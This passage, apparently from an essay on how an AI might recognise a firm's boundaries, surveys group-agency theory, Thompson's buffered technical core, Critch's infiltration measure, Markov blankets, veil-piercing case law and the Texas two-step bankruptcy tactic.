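To be an agent, a group needs more than a rule that makes its answers consistent, since a spreadsheet could apply the same rule. *Groups as fictional agents* (Moen, 2023) sets out the fuller definition that List and Pettit use. An agent has representations of its environment, goals for how things should be, and the ability to act on its environment to achieve those goals. The definition is functional, meaning it concerns what a system does, not what it is made of. Northline's accounts and maintenance records could serve as its representations and its sales targets as its goals, and its managers can act by spending its money.

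*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an older version of this idea, Peter French's 1979 argument that a company's organization chart and decision rules turn the acts of individuals into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that intentions exist only in conscious minds, so a company has them only in an "as-if" sense. The dispute is partly about words, since Velasquez and List could agree about everything that happens in Northline's boardroom and still disagree about whether to call it intention.

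Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, avoid that dispute by looking only at behavior. They compare a detailed model that includes every member of a group with a simpler one that treats the group as a single actor pursuing a goal. They change something in the detailed model, such as the members' preferences, and make the corresponding change in the simpler one. The group counts as an agent if the simpler model correctly predicts the group's response. The group's behavior must also vary with circumstances, because otherwise a stone would count as an agent that doesn't care what happens.

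A group can share a goal and still fail this test. Suppose Northline's dispatchers and depot staff can each use an old booking system or a new one. The result is worth 1 to everybody if both groups use the old system, 2 if both use the new one, and nothing if they differ. Neither group gains by switching alone, so both may stay with the old system. A single actor controlling both groups would choose the new one, so a one-actor model would then make the wrong prediction.

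Jørgensen and colleagues tried their approach on a simulation of five countries, not firms, with 1,000 citizens in all. Each citizen benefits from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffers from the world total. Each country sets its pollution level by a vote. The researchers made pollution less attractive to the citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate them into new preferences for each country, then tested its predictions on another 500. The baseline always predicted no change in pollution levels.

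They tried three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, the country chooses the level with the greatest total benefit, and payments give everyone a reason to report them honestly. Under median voting, the country adopts the middle vote. Under the third rule, a randomly chosen citizen decides as dictator.

| Voting rule | Baseline error | Simpler model's error | Reduction in error |
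|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The 95.0 percent figure mainly shows how well the network learned, because a country that maximizes its citizens' total benefit has exactly the kind of goal that the simpler model assumes. The result for median voting is more informative, because a country that follows its middle voter was not guaranteed to behave like a single actor. The random dictators failed even though each one had clear goals, because nobody could predict who would be in charge.

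Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept. The simulation doesn't test List and Pettit's argument, because each country made only one decision and so had no earlier decisions to stay consistent with. The test may also be too easy to pass. Jørgensen and colleagues mention a market of buyers and sellers as something people might intuitively treat as a collective agent, whereas Jensen and Meckling chose the wheat market as an obvious example of something without intentions. A market passes the test if it responds to a tax as a single actor would. Passing therefore shows that treating a group as an agent is useful, which is a weaker claim than Pettit's.

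### Members with plans of their own

In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen (2019) argues that List and Pettit underestimate how often members vote dishonestly. In his example, all three members of a political party believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. They vote on whether this is true and whether, if so, the party should support cutting emissions. Two members oppose cuts, so they vote no on both questions to keep the party from supporting cuts. The party therefore officially denies that greenhouse gases cause global warming, although every member believes they do.

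These two members would have won anyway, since they have a majority on the second question. Their lie makes sense only if they don't know how the others will vote, as Moen says in his later paper. But the problem is real. We can usually make sense of an agent by assuming it believes what the evidence supports. Someone who assumed this about the party would expect it to accept the science and have to look at the individual members to find out why it didn't.

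List and Pettit had anticipated strategic voting. They suggested choosing procedures that make it in members' interest to vote honestly, or encouraging members to care more about the group's reasons than about the result. Moen answers that the first works only in lucky cases and that the second requires unusually virtuous members.

He is right that group agency is fragile, but his example doesn't show that the concept is useless for prediction. Once the party has adopted its false position, an outsider can predict its speeches and votes better from that position than from its members' private beliefs. Firms also have checks that a party conference lacks. If Northline's directors wrongly voted that the vans were in good condition, the vans would still break down and customers would complain.

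In a later, more ambitious argument, Moen points out that individuals control a group's decisions even when the majority's judgments are inconsistent. In the retrial case, whoever decides whether the judges vote on the grounds or on the result also decides whether there is a retrial. A well-known theorem shows that with three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a member gain by lying. Moen concludes that we can explain what groups do by what their members want, and that we shouldn't assume more minds than we need. On his view, a group agent is at best a useful fiction. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, also denies that the voting results show that group agency can't be reduced to the agency of individuals.

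In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* (2014), Pettit had rejected the idea that group agents are fictions. One can accept, as he does, that people control a group at every step and still find the group easier to understand as a whole. Moen's approach works well for three judges whose wishes we know, but less well for a company whose budget rules and long-term contracts were made by managers who left years ago. An outsider may be unable to find out what those managers wanted, but can still predict that the company will honor the contracts. An AI that only needs to predict what Northline will do can treat it as an agent whether Pettit or Moen is right.

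The philosopher Carol Rovane accepts that groups can be agents but thinks Pettit is wrong to treat human beings as more basic. In her view, nobody is a single agent by nature. People become one by making their thoughts fit together, and they can do this across a group, within one human life or within part of one. When a manager works out what Northline should do, that thinking belongs to Northline's point of view, and the manager is less unified as an individual.

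Pettit had answered an earlier version of this view by arguing that the human being comes first. The manager can usually choose whether to join Northline, leave it, or act for it on a given day. He adds that if Northline and the manager were two persons in one head, they might want incompatible things and run out of reasons to offer each other. Two separate people could settle the matter by tossing a coin, but it is hard to imagine two persons in one head doing so. Pettit's view is less convincing for someone who has spent her whole working life in one institution than for a manager who can easily resign, though even she would be the one who decided to stay.

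### Agents that cannot suffer

Even if Northline is an agent, it doesn't follow that anyone can wrong it. A chess program pursues a goal and responds to its opponent, yet nobody thinks that switching it off mid-game wrongs it. Hurting a newborn baby is a serious wrong because she can suffer, even though she can't defend an opinion or sign a contract.

Pettit accepts that organizations have no feelings and describes them as persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety". Kuipers prefers not to call them persons. He thinks corporations are intelligent agents but probably not conscious, and he doubts that an entity without pain, fear or guilt can take responsibility as a human does. He points out that corporations can split, merge and own one another. If each had a moral claim equal to a person's, someone could create new claims by filing incorporation papers.

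Responsibility is another separate matter. Fourie distinguishes legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties by one's own actions, from moral agency, which depends on intentions and motives. Northline can sign a lease and owe damages for breaking it, whether or not it is a moral agent. Even if it were one, and we could properly blame it for breaking a promise, it would have duties, but this wouldn't show that it could suffer.

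List and Pettit's argument therefore undermines only part of Jensen and Meckling's view. A company can hold an opinion that none of its members holds, so it is more than a market in which people pursue their own aims. But the argument doesn't refute the claim that only people have interests, so an AI that stopped Northline's vans would still wrong only the people it affected.

Agency may still matter to Critch's argument. He bases his case for boundaries mainly on bargaining, which requires parties to have reasonably stable aims and an alternative if they reach no deal, but not feelings. A company that keeps its decisions consistent can be such a party, but one whose board contradicted itself every few months would be hard to bargain with, however solid its legal status.

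### One agent, several companies

The boundaries of a group agent often differ from those of a company. Northline Inc. and its subsidiary, Northline Vans Ltd, are two legal persons, but if the subsidiary's directors approve whatever the parent decides, the two companies form a single agent. That would still be true if Northline registered a third company just to hold the vans.

A company may also have no agency apart from its owner's. Elena's bakery is a legal person with its own assets and debts, but she makes all its decisions, so its views are hers. Conversely, three accountants in partnership in Carlisle could form a group agent even though English law doesn't treat their firm as a person. (The discursive dilemma requires at least three partners.) Kuipers argues that large companies are clearly distinct from even their most powerful members, and cites Apple's removal of its co-founder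 Steve Jobs in 1985. His removal shows that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but it is weaker evidence that Apple was anything more than the managers and directors who opposed him.

Group agents can also overlap. Before 1924, for example, GM and Fisher Body made decisions separately, but some of the same people took part at both firms.

It is harder to say who belongs to a group agent. Pettit allows for members who never vote, as long as they could object or leave and choose not to. This fits most shareholders, but Northline's customers and contract drivers can leave too, and few people would count the customers as part of Northline. A better guide is who or what takes part in forming the organization's decisions. Directors and managers clearly do, most shareholders do only slightly, and a driver who just follows the route on his screen hardly does at all.

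But if Northline leaves its daily routing, including his route, to the dispatch vendor's software, then part of its decision-making runs on another company's servers. An AI that altered the routing rules on those servers would be interfering with how Northline makes decisions.

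## The organization as an open system that protects its core

Northline's routing software works from orders, addresses and traffic reports that come from outside the firm. Sociologists call an organization that depends on exchanges with its surroundings an open system. Yet a production line or a fleet of vans runs best when nothing unexpected reaches it. *Organizations in Action* (1967), by the American sociologist James D. Thompson, describes how organizations deal with this conflict. His account comes closer than the other theories of the firm to describing a membrane, because it concerns what an organization lets in and how.

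### Keeping the line steady

Thompson's "technical core" is the part of an organization that does its basic work, such as a factory's assembly line. He argued that organizations try to seal this core off from outside influences. Kamps and Pólos (1999), in *Reducing Uncertainty*, set out the methods he described, which an invented chocolate factory can illustrate:

- Buffering absorbs shocks with stocks. The factory keeps a month's supply of cocoa butter, so a late ship doesn't stop the line.
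- Levelling makes the shocks smaller. The factory offers shops a discount in summer, when few people buy chocolate.
- Forecasting prepares for changes that the factory can't absorb or level. It trains extra workers in January because Easter orders always follow.
- Rationing is the last resort. If the Easter orders still exceed what the line can make, each shop gets 70 percent of what it ordered.

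Kamps and Pólos translated Thompson's argument into formal logic and used a computer program to prove versions of all his propositions about sealing off the core except the one about rationing. They also derived a method he hadn't mentioned, which is to loosen fixed constraints such as new laws. They cite research showing that American employers collectively shaped what it meant to comply with equal-opportunity law. The proofs show that Thompson's argument is coherent, but they assume that organizations try to reduce uncertainty for their core, which is much of what a skeptic would question.

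*Organizational Buffering* (Lynn, 2005), a review of the subject, found only five published tests of whether buffering reduces the effects of outside turbulence, and two of those strayed far from Thompson's idea. The other three gave mixed results. One found more buffering in larger organizations and in those facing more uncertainty, as Thompson's reasoning suggests. Another found that school systems buffered more than oil producers. Thompson expected the reverse, because a school can hardly seal off its work from its pupils.

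Lynn reports that some managers and scholars want less buffering, complaining that inventory costs money and makes employees less alert to the market. He also describes software that connects suppliers directly to the people on the production line, bypassing managers and buyers. But some leading companies seem to have tied themselves so closely to their existing customers that they failed when their markets changed suddenly. How much a firm seals off its core is partly its managers' choice, so an AI can't assume that every direct link to the production line is a breach.

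Very small firms may have nothing to seal off. Kamps and Pólos point out that in a family firm with few employees, the owner often manages the business and does the technical work too. Elena bakes the bread and answers the phone, so she is her bakery's only filter. An AI that respected Elena's boundary as a person would already be respecting her firm's.

### The people at the edge

Larger organizations assign particular people, such as salespeople, buyers and lawyers, to deal with outsiders. Howard Aldrich and Diane Herker described two functions of these "boundary spanners" in 1977. McDaniel's *Boundary Spanners As Organizational Communicators* lists them as processing incoming information and representing the organization to the outside world.

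Processing information includes deciding what to leave out. A retailer's buyer might tell Northline's account manager that the retailer is "looking at its options", cancel a lunch and ask about notice periods. The account manager tells the dispatchers only that they should expect a third fewer parcels in the spring. Aldrich and Herker called this uncertainty absorption, because the dispatchers receive a conclusion without the doubtful evidence behind it. This gives the account manager power, since few people inside Northline can check her conclusion.

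These two functions roughly match Critch's two kinds of boundary. Staff act as the passive boundary when they take in information and as the active one when they speak for the firm. Unlike a cell membrane, though, staff can have divided loyalties. McDaniel describes earlier research by J. Stacy Adams on how boundary spanners have to understand outsiders well enough to deal with them, which can make their colleagues suspicious.

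### Four boundaries for one firm

A filter around the core is only one candidate for an organization's edge. In *Organizational Boundaries and Theories of Organization* (2005), Filipe Santos and Kathleen Eisenhardt distinguished four kinds of boundary, which need not coincide. At Northline they might fall as follows:

| Boundary | What it encloses | At Northline |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Activities the firm owns instead of buying in | The vans and the mechanics' work, but not the franchised depot |
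| Power | The firm's sphere of influence | Also the depot and the contract drivers |
| Competence | The firm's portfolio of resources | Route records and the dispatchers' skills |
| Identity | Those whom members think of as "we" | Perhaps a depot clerk in Northline uniform, perhaps not |

Coase and Williamson tried to explain the efficiency boundary. In *Constructing Markets and Shaping Boundaries*, Santos and Eisenhardt (2009) followed five American technology ventures through their first five years. From 46 interviews, they identified 13 to 15 major boundary decisions at each firm, such as acquisitions and alliances. They concluded that the power boundary mattered most and that successful founders used these decisions to dominate new markets. All five ventures survived long enough to go public, so the study can't show whether failed firms had tried the same thing.

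An AI has little reason to protect a firm's power boundary. If Northline can dictate terms to the depot's owner, she is inside its sphere of influence, but helping her find a better franchise would not intrude on Northline. An AI has more reason to protect the filter around a firm's own work, and Critch's measure gives a way to test whether something has bypassed that filter.

### A coin toss on the production line

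In the chocolate factory, we can treat the production line, its stocks and its schedule as the inside. The sales desk's order book is the passive boundary, shipments and invoices are the active boundary, and the customers are the environment. Infiltration is how much better an observer who already knows today's state of the factory and its order book could predict tomorrow's production if she also knew about the customers.

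Infiltration is zero if all news of demand reaches production through the sales desk. This is true even if production follows every swing in demand, because the order book already contains everything about the customers that affects production.

Now suppose a large customer secretly texts the line supervisor every evening. The customer tosses a fair coin and asks for dark chocolate if it lands heads and milk chocolate if it lands tails. The next day, the line obeys. Without the coin, the observer's uncertainty about tomorrow's chocolate is

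−½ log₂ ½ − ½ log₂ ½ = 1 bit

Once she knows how the coin landed, she has no uncertainty left, so infiltration is one bit a day. If the supervisor randomly made the wrong kind one day in ten, 0.47 bits of uncertainty would remain and infiltration would be 0.53 bits a day.

If the customer tossed the same coin but placed the order with the sales desk, the result would be in the order book before the production line acted on it. Infiltration would be zero again, although the factory would make the same chocolate. The measure therefore separates ordinary trade, in which customers influence production through the firm's own gates, from influence that bypasses them.

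This measure can miss a bypass, though. If the customer secretly orders dark chocolate every day, infiltration is zero because an observer who knows the pattern has nothing left to learn, even though the customer completely controls what the line makes. Infiltration is also zero if the customer sends the sales desk a copy of each text, even if the supervisor never looks at the order book. To find out which message controls the line, someone would have to change one and see what happens.

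### People who go home at night

The measure can also give a positive result when nobody has intruded. The line supervisor belongs to a family and perhaps to a union and a football club. If his daughter gives him the flu, the line slows down, and the measure counts this as infiltration because an observer who knew she was ill could have predicted it. We could avoid this by treating the staff as part of the passive boundary, but then the people who run the line would no longer be inside the firm.

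Influence within a firm is also often weaker than influence across its boundary. McDaniel describes studies by Michael Tushman and colleagues, who argued that departments find it harder to communicate with each other because each develops its own vocabulary and way of thinking. Northline's dispatchers might deal with the software vendor every hour and with Northline's accountants once a month. Drawing the boundary where influence is weakest would put the vendor inside with the dispatchers and leave the accountants out.

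The result also depends on which variables the observer chooses and how often she looks. If she checks the factory only once a week, an order that a customer is planning on Monday can pass through the sales desk and reach the production line before she checks again. Knowing the customer's plans would have helped her predict production, so infiltration is positive even though the order properly went through the sales desk.

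### Boundaries in the world or in the model

Critch's boundary is a version of a Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced for networks of variables. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) defines the blanket of a set of variables as the smallest group of other variables that, once known, makes everything else irrelevant to that set. A cup's blanket is its surface, because all influence between inside and outside must pass through the wall, the rim or the handle. The British neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the concept by treating blankets as the physical boundaries of living things.

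Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues argue in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that Friston's followers confuse a model with the world it describes. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", which is a feature of a scientist's model, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary in the world. The mathematics alone can't show that a Friston blanket exists. Claiming that one does requires further assumptions, and the claim then rests mostly on those assumptions.

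Their article drew 35 published commentaries. One of them, *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022), objects that organisms constantly destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so a stable blanket can't be a feature of an organism. Firms do this too, whenever a salesperson leaves or a new ordering system replaces an old one. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) replies that many of the criticisms apply only to fixed blankets, and offers a method for detecting boundaries that move, like the edge of a flame. This answers the objection about change, but the observer still has to choose what to measure, which is the greater problem for firms.

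Researchers who use Markov blankets often make this choice openly. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) notes that an organism has blankets around its cells, organs and whole body, and that researchers choose the one that suits their goal. Someone studying Northline could likewise choose the dispatch office, Northline Vans Ltd or the whole group.

Work on organizations is at an early stage. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) suggests only that social groups could be seen as having Markov blankets. Fox (2021), in *Active Inference*, applies Friston's framework to companies and finds that it suits highly repetitive work best and one-off projects much less well. This is plausible because a production line that repeats the same task thousands of times gives an observer enough data to estimate what affects it, while a company building a single bridge does not.

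The critics seem right about firms, which weakens Critch's argument that outsiders can agree on a boundary more easily than on what someone wants.

But the sales desk and the login page exist whichever model an observer uses. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) treat Markov blankets as modeling tools and ask whether a system produces and renews its own boundary. They point out that pendulums and candles may fit the same statistical descriptions as organisms. Their theory is about living things, but the question also works for firms. Northline hires a new account manager when the old one leaves, and it pays to keep its booking system running. An AI trying to find the firm's edge would do better to look for gates the firm maintains than to calculate a Markov blanket.

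### Going around the gate

On this view, an AI intrudes on an organization if it disables or bypasses the organization's filter, no matter who owns the equipment. For example, an AI that shut down the dispatch vendor's servers would disable part of Northline's filter, because Northline uses those servers to take in orders and turn them into routes. Under Grossman and Hart's theory, the AI would wrong only the vendor. Northline would keep this protection even if it moved its vans to a new subsidiary, since the orders would still come in the same way.

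Harming something that a firm depends on is not enough. If an AI persuaded the nearest fuel station to close, Northline's vans might stop for a morning, but the fuel station doesn't decide what reaches Northline's dispatchers. By contrast, an AI that sent a false route straight to a driver's phone would be going around the dispatchers, even if the phone belonged to the driver. (Computer access law has its own tests for such cases.)

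An AI could also disable the filter by overloading it. If it placed 50,000 fake bookings, each would arrive through the proper channel, so infiltration could be zero, but the staff could no longer find the real orders. A single fake booking wouldn't disable the filter, so the AI would need a separate rule against deception to rule it out.

Outsiders can sometimes legitimately reach a firm's core without going through its managers. A safety inspector, for example, may have a legal right to walk onto the factory floor without their consent. If a worker asks an AI whether the cleaning fluid on the line is poisonous, a truthful answer bypasses whatever the managers have chosen to tell him, and it may change what the line does the next day. The AI should still answer, because a firm's reasonable authority to decide who gives its workers orders doesn't entitle it to control what they learn about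 a danger to themselves.

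## When courts set the separate company aside

Suppose Northline divides its 40 vans equally among 20 new companies, so that a pedestrian hit by a van can sue only the two-van company that owns it. The six accounts of the firm differ on whether a court should let this division defeat her claim. Most of them explain where a firm ends rather than who should pay its debts, but each suggests how a court that followed it would rule.

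| A firm is | Would the court ignore the division? |
|---|---|
| A way to avoid the costs of the market | Yes, because the same managers direct every van |
| A web of contracts | Yes for a customer whom Northline misled about which company she was dealing with, but unclear for a stranger |
| The assets its owner controls | Yes, because the same people decide how to use every van |
| A legally separate pool of assets | No, unless Northline ignored the pools itself, for example by paying one company's bills with another's money |
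| An agent in its own right | Yes, if the twenty boards approve whatever Northline decides |
| An open system with a protected core | Yes, if one dispatch office handles all the orders |

(Hansmann and Kraakman would let the pedestrian collect from Northline Inc., but they proposed that as a change in the law.)

### A company of one

Aron Salomon, a London leather merchant, turned his boot business into a company in 1892. The law required seven shareholders, so his wife and five of his children took one share each and he took the rest. He also took part of the price as debentures, a kind of secured loan, which put him ahead of the suppliers if the company failed. The company soon failed, and the debenture holders' claims would have left nothing for the unsecured creditors, according to LawLex, an online case summary. The liquidator, whose job was to wind up the company, argued that it was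 a sham that had never had an independent existence, and that Salomon should cover its trading debts.

Salomon, by then poor enough to appeal as a pauper, won in the House of Lords in 1896 (*Salomon v A Salomon & Co Ltd*, usually cited as 1897). The judges considered only what the statute required. It required seven shareholders but did not require them to be independent of each other. Lord Herschell asked why a creditor should care whether seven people owned the capital or one person owned nearly all of it.

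That question is fair to ask a supplier, who chose to give credit to a company with "Limited" in its name, but much less fair to ask someone hit by one of the company's vehicles, who made no such choice.

### Two cabs each

In *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (1958), a New York Supreme Court judge described a fleet of 300 taxis owned by 150 companies, which shared their officers, mechanics, dispatchers and bookkeepers. Claims adjusters told him they could offer no more than $3,500 for the injury in the case, because the company that owned the taxi had only two cabs, worth $2,300 each, and a bond that paid at most $5,000 to any one person. The victim could therefore recover at most $9,600. At the same price per cab, the whole fleet was worth $690,000.

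New York's highest court considered a similar arrangement in *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966). William Carlton controlled ten companies with two cabs each, and one of the cabs hit John Walkovszky. Each cab carried $10,000 of liability insurance, the minimum under state law, according to Caddell's summary of the case. Walkovszky sued Carlton and all ten companies.

The majority held that the plaintiff had not alleged enough to make Carlton pay. It separated two claims that he had combined. If the ten companies were really one business, he might collect from all ten, but that would not make Carlton personally liable. To reach Carlton's own money, he had to show that Carlton was running the business as a personal affair, for example by moving money in and out of the companies as he pleased. The majority added that if the minimum insurance was too low, the legislature could raise it. Judge Keating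 dissented. He thought Carlton had deliberately kept the companies short of capital to avoid paying for accidents that a large fleet was bound to cause.

Coase, or Grossman and Hart, could easily have shown that Carlton's ten companies were one firm, but this would have given Walkovszky a claim on only eighteen more cabs, which were apparently mortgaged. A theory of where the firm ends can justify pooling the assets of sister companies, but a further argument is needed to hold their owner liable.

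### What judges look for

American courts usually ask whether an owner controlled the company completely, mixed its money with their own, gave it too little capital for the risks it ran, neglected formalities such as board meetings, or used it to commit fraud or injustice. No single factor is normally enough. Judges often announce the result by calling the company the owner's "alter ego" or "instrumentality", labels that explain very little. In 1926 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo complained that the subject was "still enveloped in the mists of metaphor".

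Thompson (1991), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil*, tried to find out what lay behind the metaphors. He gathered 1,583 reported American cases decided up to 1985 and recorded the reasons the judges gave. Some of the results were:

| What the judge found | Cases | Courts pierced the veil in |
|---|---|---|
| The company was an "alter ego" | 181 | 96% |
| Misrepresentation | 169 | 94% |
| The owner's and company's affairs were intertwined | 63 | 86% |
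| Too little capital | 120 | 73% |
| Neglected formalities | 151 | 67% |
| Domination and control | 551 | 57% |
| The same directors | 152 | 43% |

The first row means little, because a judge who has decided to pierce the veil will call the company an alter ego. Judges mentioned control far more often than anything else on the list, but they pierced in only a little more than half of those cases. When companies shared directors, courts pierced about as often as in the full set of cases, where the rate was 40 percent. Deception made a large difference, and when judges noted that nobody had misled the plaintiff, they pierced in only 30 of 391 cases.

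This fits the contract and asset-pool accounts better than the accounts based on control. But judges can choose which facts to mention after deciding a case, so the percentages partly reflect how they justify their decisions.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Gevurtz's *Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil?* (2025) examines more than 300 decisions from a period of almost four years, all of which allowed piercing. In about three-quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company. Gevurtz concludes that the doctrine is more rational than its critics say. But he studied only cases the plaintiff won, so he can't show how often courts refuse to pierce when owners have done the same things.

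English law gives judges less freedom. The leading modern case is the UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013), which arose from a divorce. The husband's companies owned several houses, and his wife wanted them as part of her settlement. The court gave them to her without piercing the veil, because it inferred that the companies were holding the houses on trust for him.

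IndiaCorpLaw's *Petrodel v Prest* (2013) sets out two principles that Lord Sumption distinguished in the case. Under the concealment principle, a court can look behind a company to see who is really acting. He did not count this as piercing the veil, because the court is only establishing the facts. Under the evasion principle, a court can set the company aside if someone already owes a duty and uses a company they control to evade it. One of his examples was Gilford Motor's case against a former managing director, who had promised not to solicit its customers and then set up a company to do so. The court ordered both him and his company to stop.

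This test depends heavily on the order of events. Carlton would have been safe because he formed the companies long before the accident, when he owed Walkovszky nothing. Northline Inc. would also be safe if it split up the vans this year and one of them hit somebody next year. If Northline moved the vans after an accident, the victim would generally have to rely on separate rules that let courts reverse transfers made to keep assets from creditors.

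It is less clear how firmly English law is committed to this distinction. Lord Clarke pointed out that nobody had discussed it in argument, and Lord Walker said the court did not strictly need to comment on piercing the veil, since it had already decided who owned the houses.

### Counting the cases

The 40 percent success rate covers only reported decisions, so it does not measure how often limited liability fails. Thompson acknowledges that many decisions go unreported, most lawsuits settle, and most disputes never become lawsuits. When both sides can see who would win, they have good reason to settle, so the cases that remain are disproportionately the doubtful ones. Plaintiffs might win a similar share of those whether the rule is strict or lenient.

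Thompson found the rate's stability somewhat reassuring. It was 41 percent before 1960 and 39 percent in the 1980s, and it barely differed between state and federal courts. Garcia-Gallont and Kilpinen (2015), in *If the Veil Doesn't Fit*, pooled later studies with new data and also found no significant downward trend. But one would also expect a stable rate if people adjusted to changes in the law by bringing different cases, so it is weak evidence about whether the veil has become harder to pierce.

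Comparisons between kinds of owner are somewhat more informative. In Thompson's sample, courts pierced the corporate veil in 50 percent of cases against companies with one individual shareholder, 46 percent with two or three, and 35 percent with more than three but no publicly traded shares. They did so in 37 percent of cases seeking to reach a parent company and 42 percent of those seeking to reach a sister company.

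The legal line between a company and its shareholders is about as firm as any in company law when the company is public, meaning that anyone can buy its shares. Plaintiffs failed in all nine cases involving public companies. That is a small sample, but it is striking that there were so few cases. The nearest thing to an exception was a 1944 Supreme Court decision that made several thousand shareholders of a bank's holding company pay toward the bank's debts. That decision depended on a banking statute that imposed extra liability on bank shareholders.

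In Thompson's sample, courts pierced the corporate veil in 42 percent of contract cases but only 31 percent of tort cases. This surprised scholars, who had expected courts to be more generous to accident victims than to lenders, who could have protected themselves. The gap may be partly due to the tort defendants, about two-thirds of whom were corporate shareholders, against whom plaintiffs did worse anyway. The contract rate was still higher after leaving out misrepresentation cases, which mostly involve contracts. A larger collection of 2,908 cases, going back to 1658, similarly treats fraud as its own category because it can occur in both contract and tort cases.

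Courts usually refuse when owners ask them to set the separate company aside for the owners' own benefit. Companies that asked courts to disregard their own separateness succeeded in only 22 of 164 cases. A parent company might argue, for example, that it and its subsidiary are really one employer, because an injured worker would then be limited to workers' compensation and could not sue the parent. Judges told such companies, in effect, that they had chosen the arrangement and had to accept the consequences. That is hard to explain if courts are simply looking for the real firm, because the real firm doesn't change depending on who asks.

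### What parents do with the shield

Whether a court will set the company aside also affects how owners behave beforehand. The 1980 federal law commonly called Superfund makes the owners and operators of toxic sites pay to clean them up. CPC International owned a chemical company whose Michigan plant had left a great deal of industrial waste. *U.S. v. Bestfoods* decided when a parent company like CPC has to pay.

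The Supreme Court left one other way to hold a parent liable without piercing the veil. Mondaq's *Environmental Law Bulletin* explains that a parent is directly liable if it operates the polluting plant, but not simply because it operates the subsidiary. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budget are normal oversight, but having one of the parent's own employees run the plant may not be. The distinction resembles the open-system account, because a parent that gives orders directly to the people handling the waste, instead of working through the subsidiary's managers, bypasses the managers' gate.

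In the Department of Justice's *Statement by Lois J. Schiffer* (1998), the government's chief environmental lawyer said the ruling confirmed that polluters should pay for their messes. But the ruling also gave parent companies new protection in about half the country, where federal appeals courts had held them liable if they controlled a subsidiary or, in some regions, if they merely could have. It changed little elsewhere, because courts there already required plaintiffs to pierce the veil.

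Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used this difference to measure the protection's effect. They compared plants in the two groups of regions from 1994 to 2003, using reports the plants filed with the Environmental Protection Agency. Toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5 to 9 percent in the newly protected regions relative to the others, and by about 17 percent among plants with publicly traded parents. Plants with no parent company showed no increase, which makes it less likely that a local recession or a change in public attitudes caused the increase elsewhere.

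Akey and Appel found that the plants cut back by 15 to 17 percent on changes to equipment and processes that reduce pollution. They found no sign that the plants were producing more. The increase in pollution came mainly from the less solvent subsidiaries, as one would expect, since the parent's protection matters only when the subsidiary can't pay.

This is unusually good evidence that the legal line changes what firms do. But the percentages are relative to the average of a logarithmic measure, and about 85 percent of the entries report no ground pollution at all, so total tonnage may not have risen by the same percentage. The legal rule also varied only between eleven court regions, so the result could owe more to chance than a sample of thousands of plants would suggest, though it held when Akey and Appel dropped any one region.

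A 2008 ruling in the opposite direction seems to have reduced pollution. In a case about the company Apex Oil, a court made it harder for firms to shed certain cleanup duties in bankruptcy, which left less money for their lenders. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) reports that lenders charged the affected firms more and that those firms then polluted less.

### The Texas two-step

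Carlton divided his business before the accident. A company that already faces thousands of claims is too late to do that, but Texas law offers another method, which lawyers call the Texas two-step. A Texas company first divides itself into two or more companies and chooses which of them gets each asset and each debt. Under the statute, the division does not count as a transfer, so creditors have a harder time using the rules against moving assets out of their reach, though lawyers dispute how much harder. The company that got the debts then files for bankruptcy, which halts the lawsuits against it, and asks the judge to halt the lawsuits against its affiliates as well.

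Suppose a delivery business worth $10 million faces injury claims of $15 million. It splits into two companies, one with the vans, the depots and $9 million of the value, and the other with the claims and the remaining $1 million. If a court let the split stand, the victims would get about 7 cents on the dollar instead of 67, and the owners would keep a $9 million business.

Any judge would be suspicious of that, so the company with the vans usually signs a funding agreement promising to cover the claims up to some limit. If the limit is high enough, the victims can draw on as much money as before. But they lose the chance to put their cases to juries one at a time, because a single bankruptcy court now controls the process.

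Thousands of people said that Johnson & Johnson's talc-based baby powder had given them cancer. In October 2021 the company moved their claims from the subsidiary that had sold the powder to a new company, LTL Management, which also received a funding agreement worth about $61.5 billion. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later. In January 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed because a company with that much money to draw on was not in financial distress. LTL filed again that April, and a court dismissed the second case in July.

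Under the appeals court's reasoning, a rich company can hardly do an honest two-step, because the new company doesn't need bankruptcy if its funding agreement is generous, and the division looks like a fraud on the victims if the agreement is stingy. Other courts have been more tolerant. In 2023 the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina upheld an order that shielded Georgia-Pacific from asbestos lawsuits while Bestwall, the company to which it had assigned the claims, was in bankruptcy.

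Johnson & Johnson made its third attempt in Texas, through a subsidiary called Red River Talc. In 2025 a bankruptcy judge rejected its proposed settlement of about $9 billion, citing problems with the claimants' votes and with terms that would have protected companies that were not bankrupt. ABC News' *Johnson & Johnson proposes $5.5 billion talc settlement* (2026) reports that the company chose not to appeal and went back to fighting the claims in court.

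In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson offered $5.5 billion to settle the remaining ovarian-cancer claims if at least 95 percent of claimants take part. ABC13 Houston's *Johnson & Johnson offers up to $5.5 billion* (2026) puts the number of lawsuits in the tens of thousands. The company expects to pay $3 billion in 2027 and more in 2028, and Knauth's *J&J reaches sweeping talc deal that could end decade of litigation* (2026) notes that the total could be higher if enough people join.

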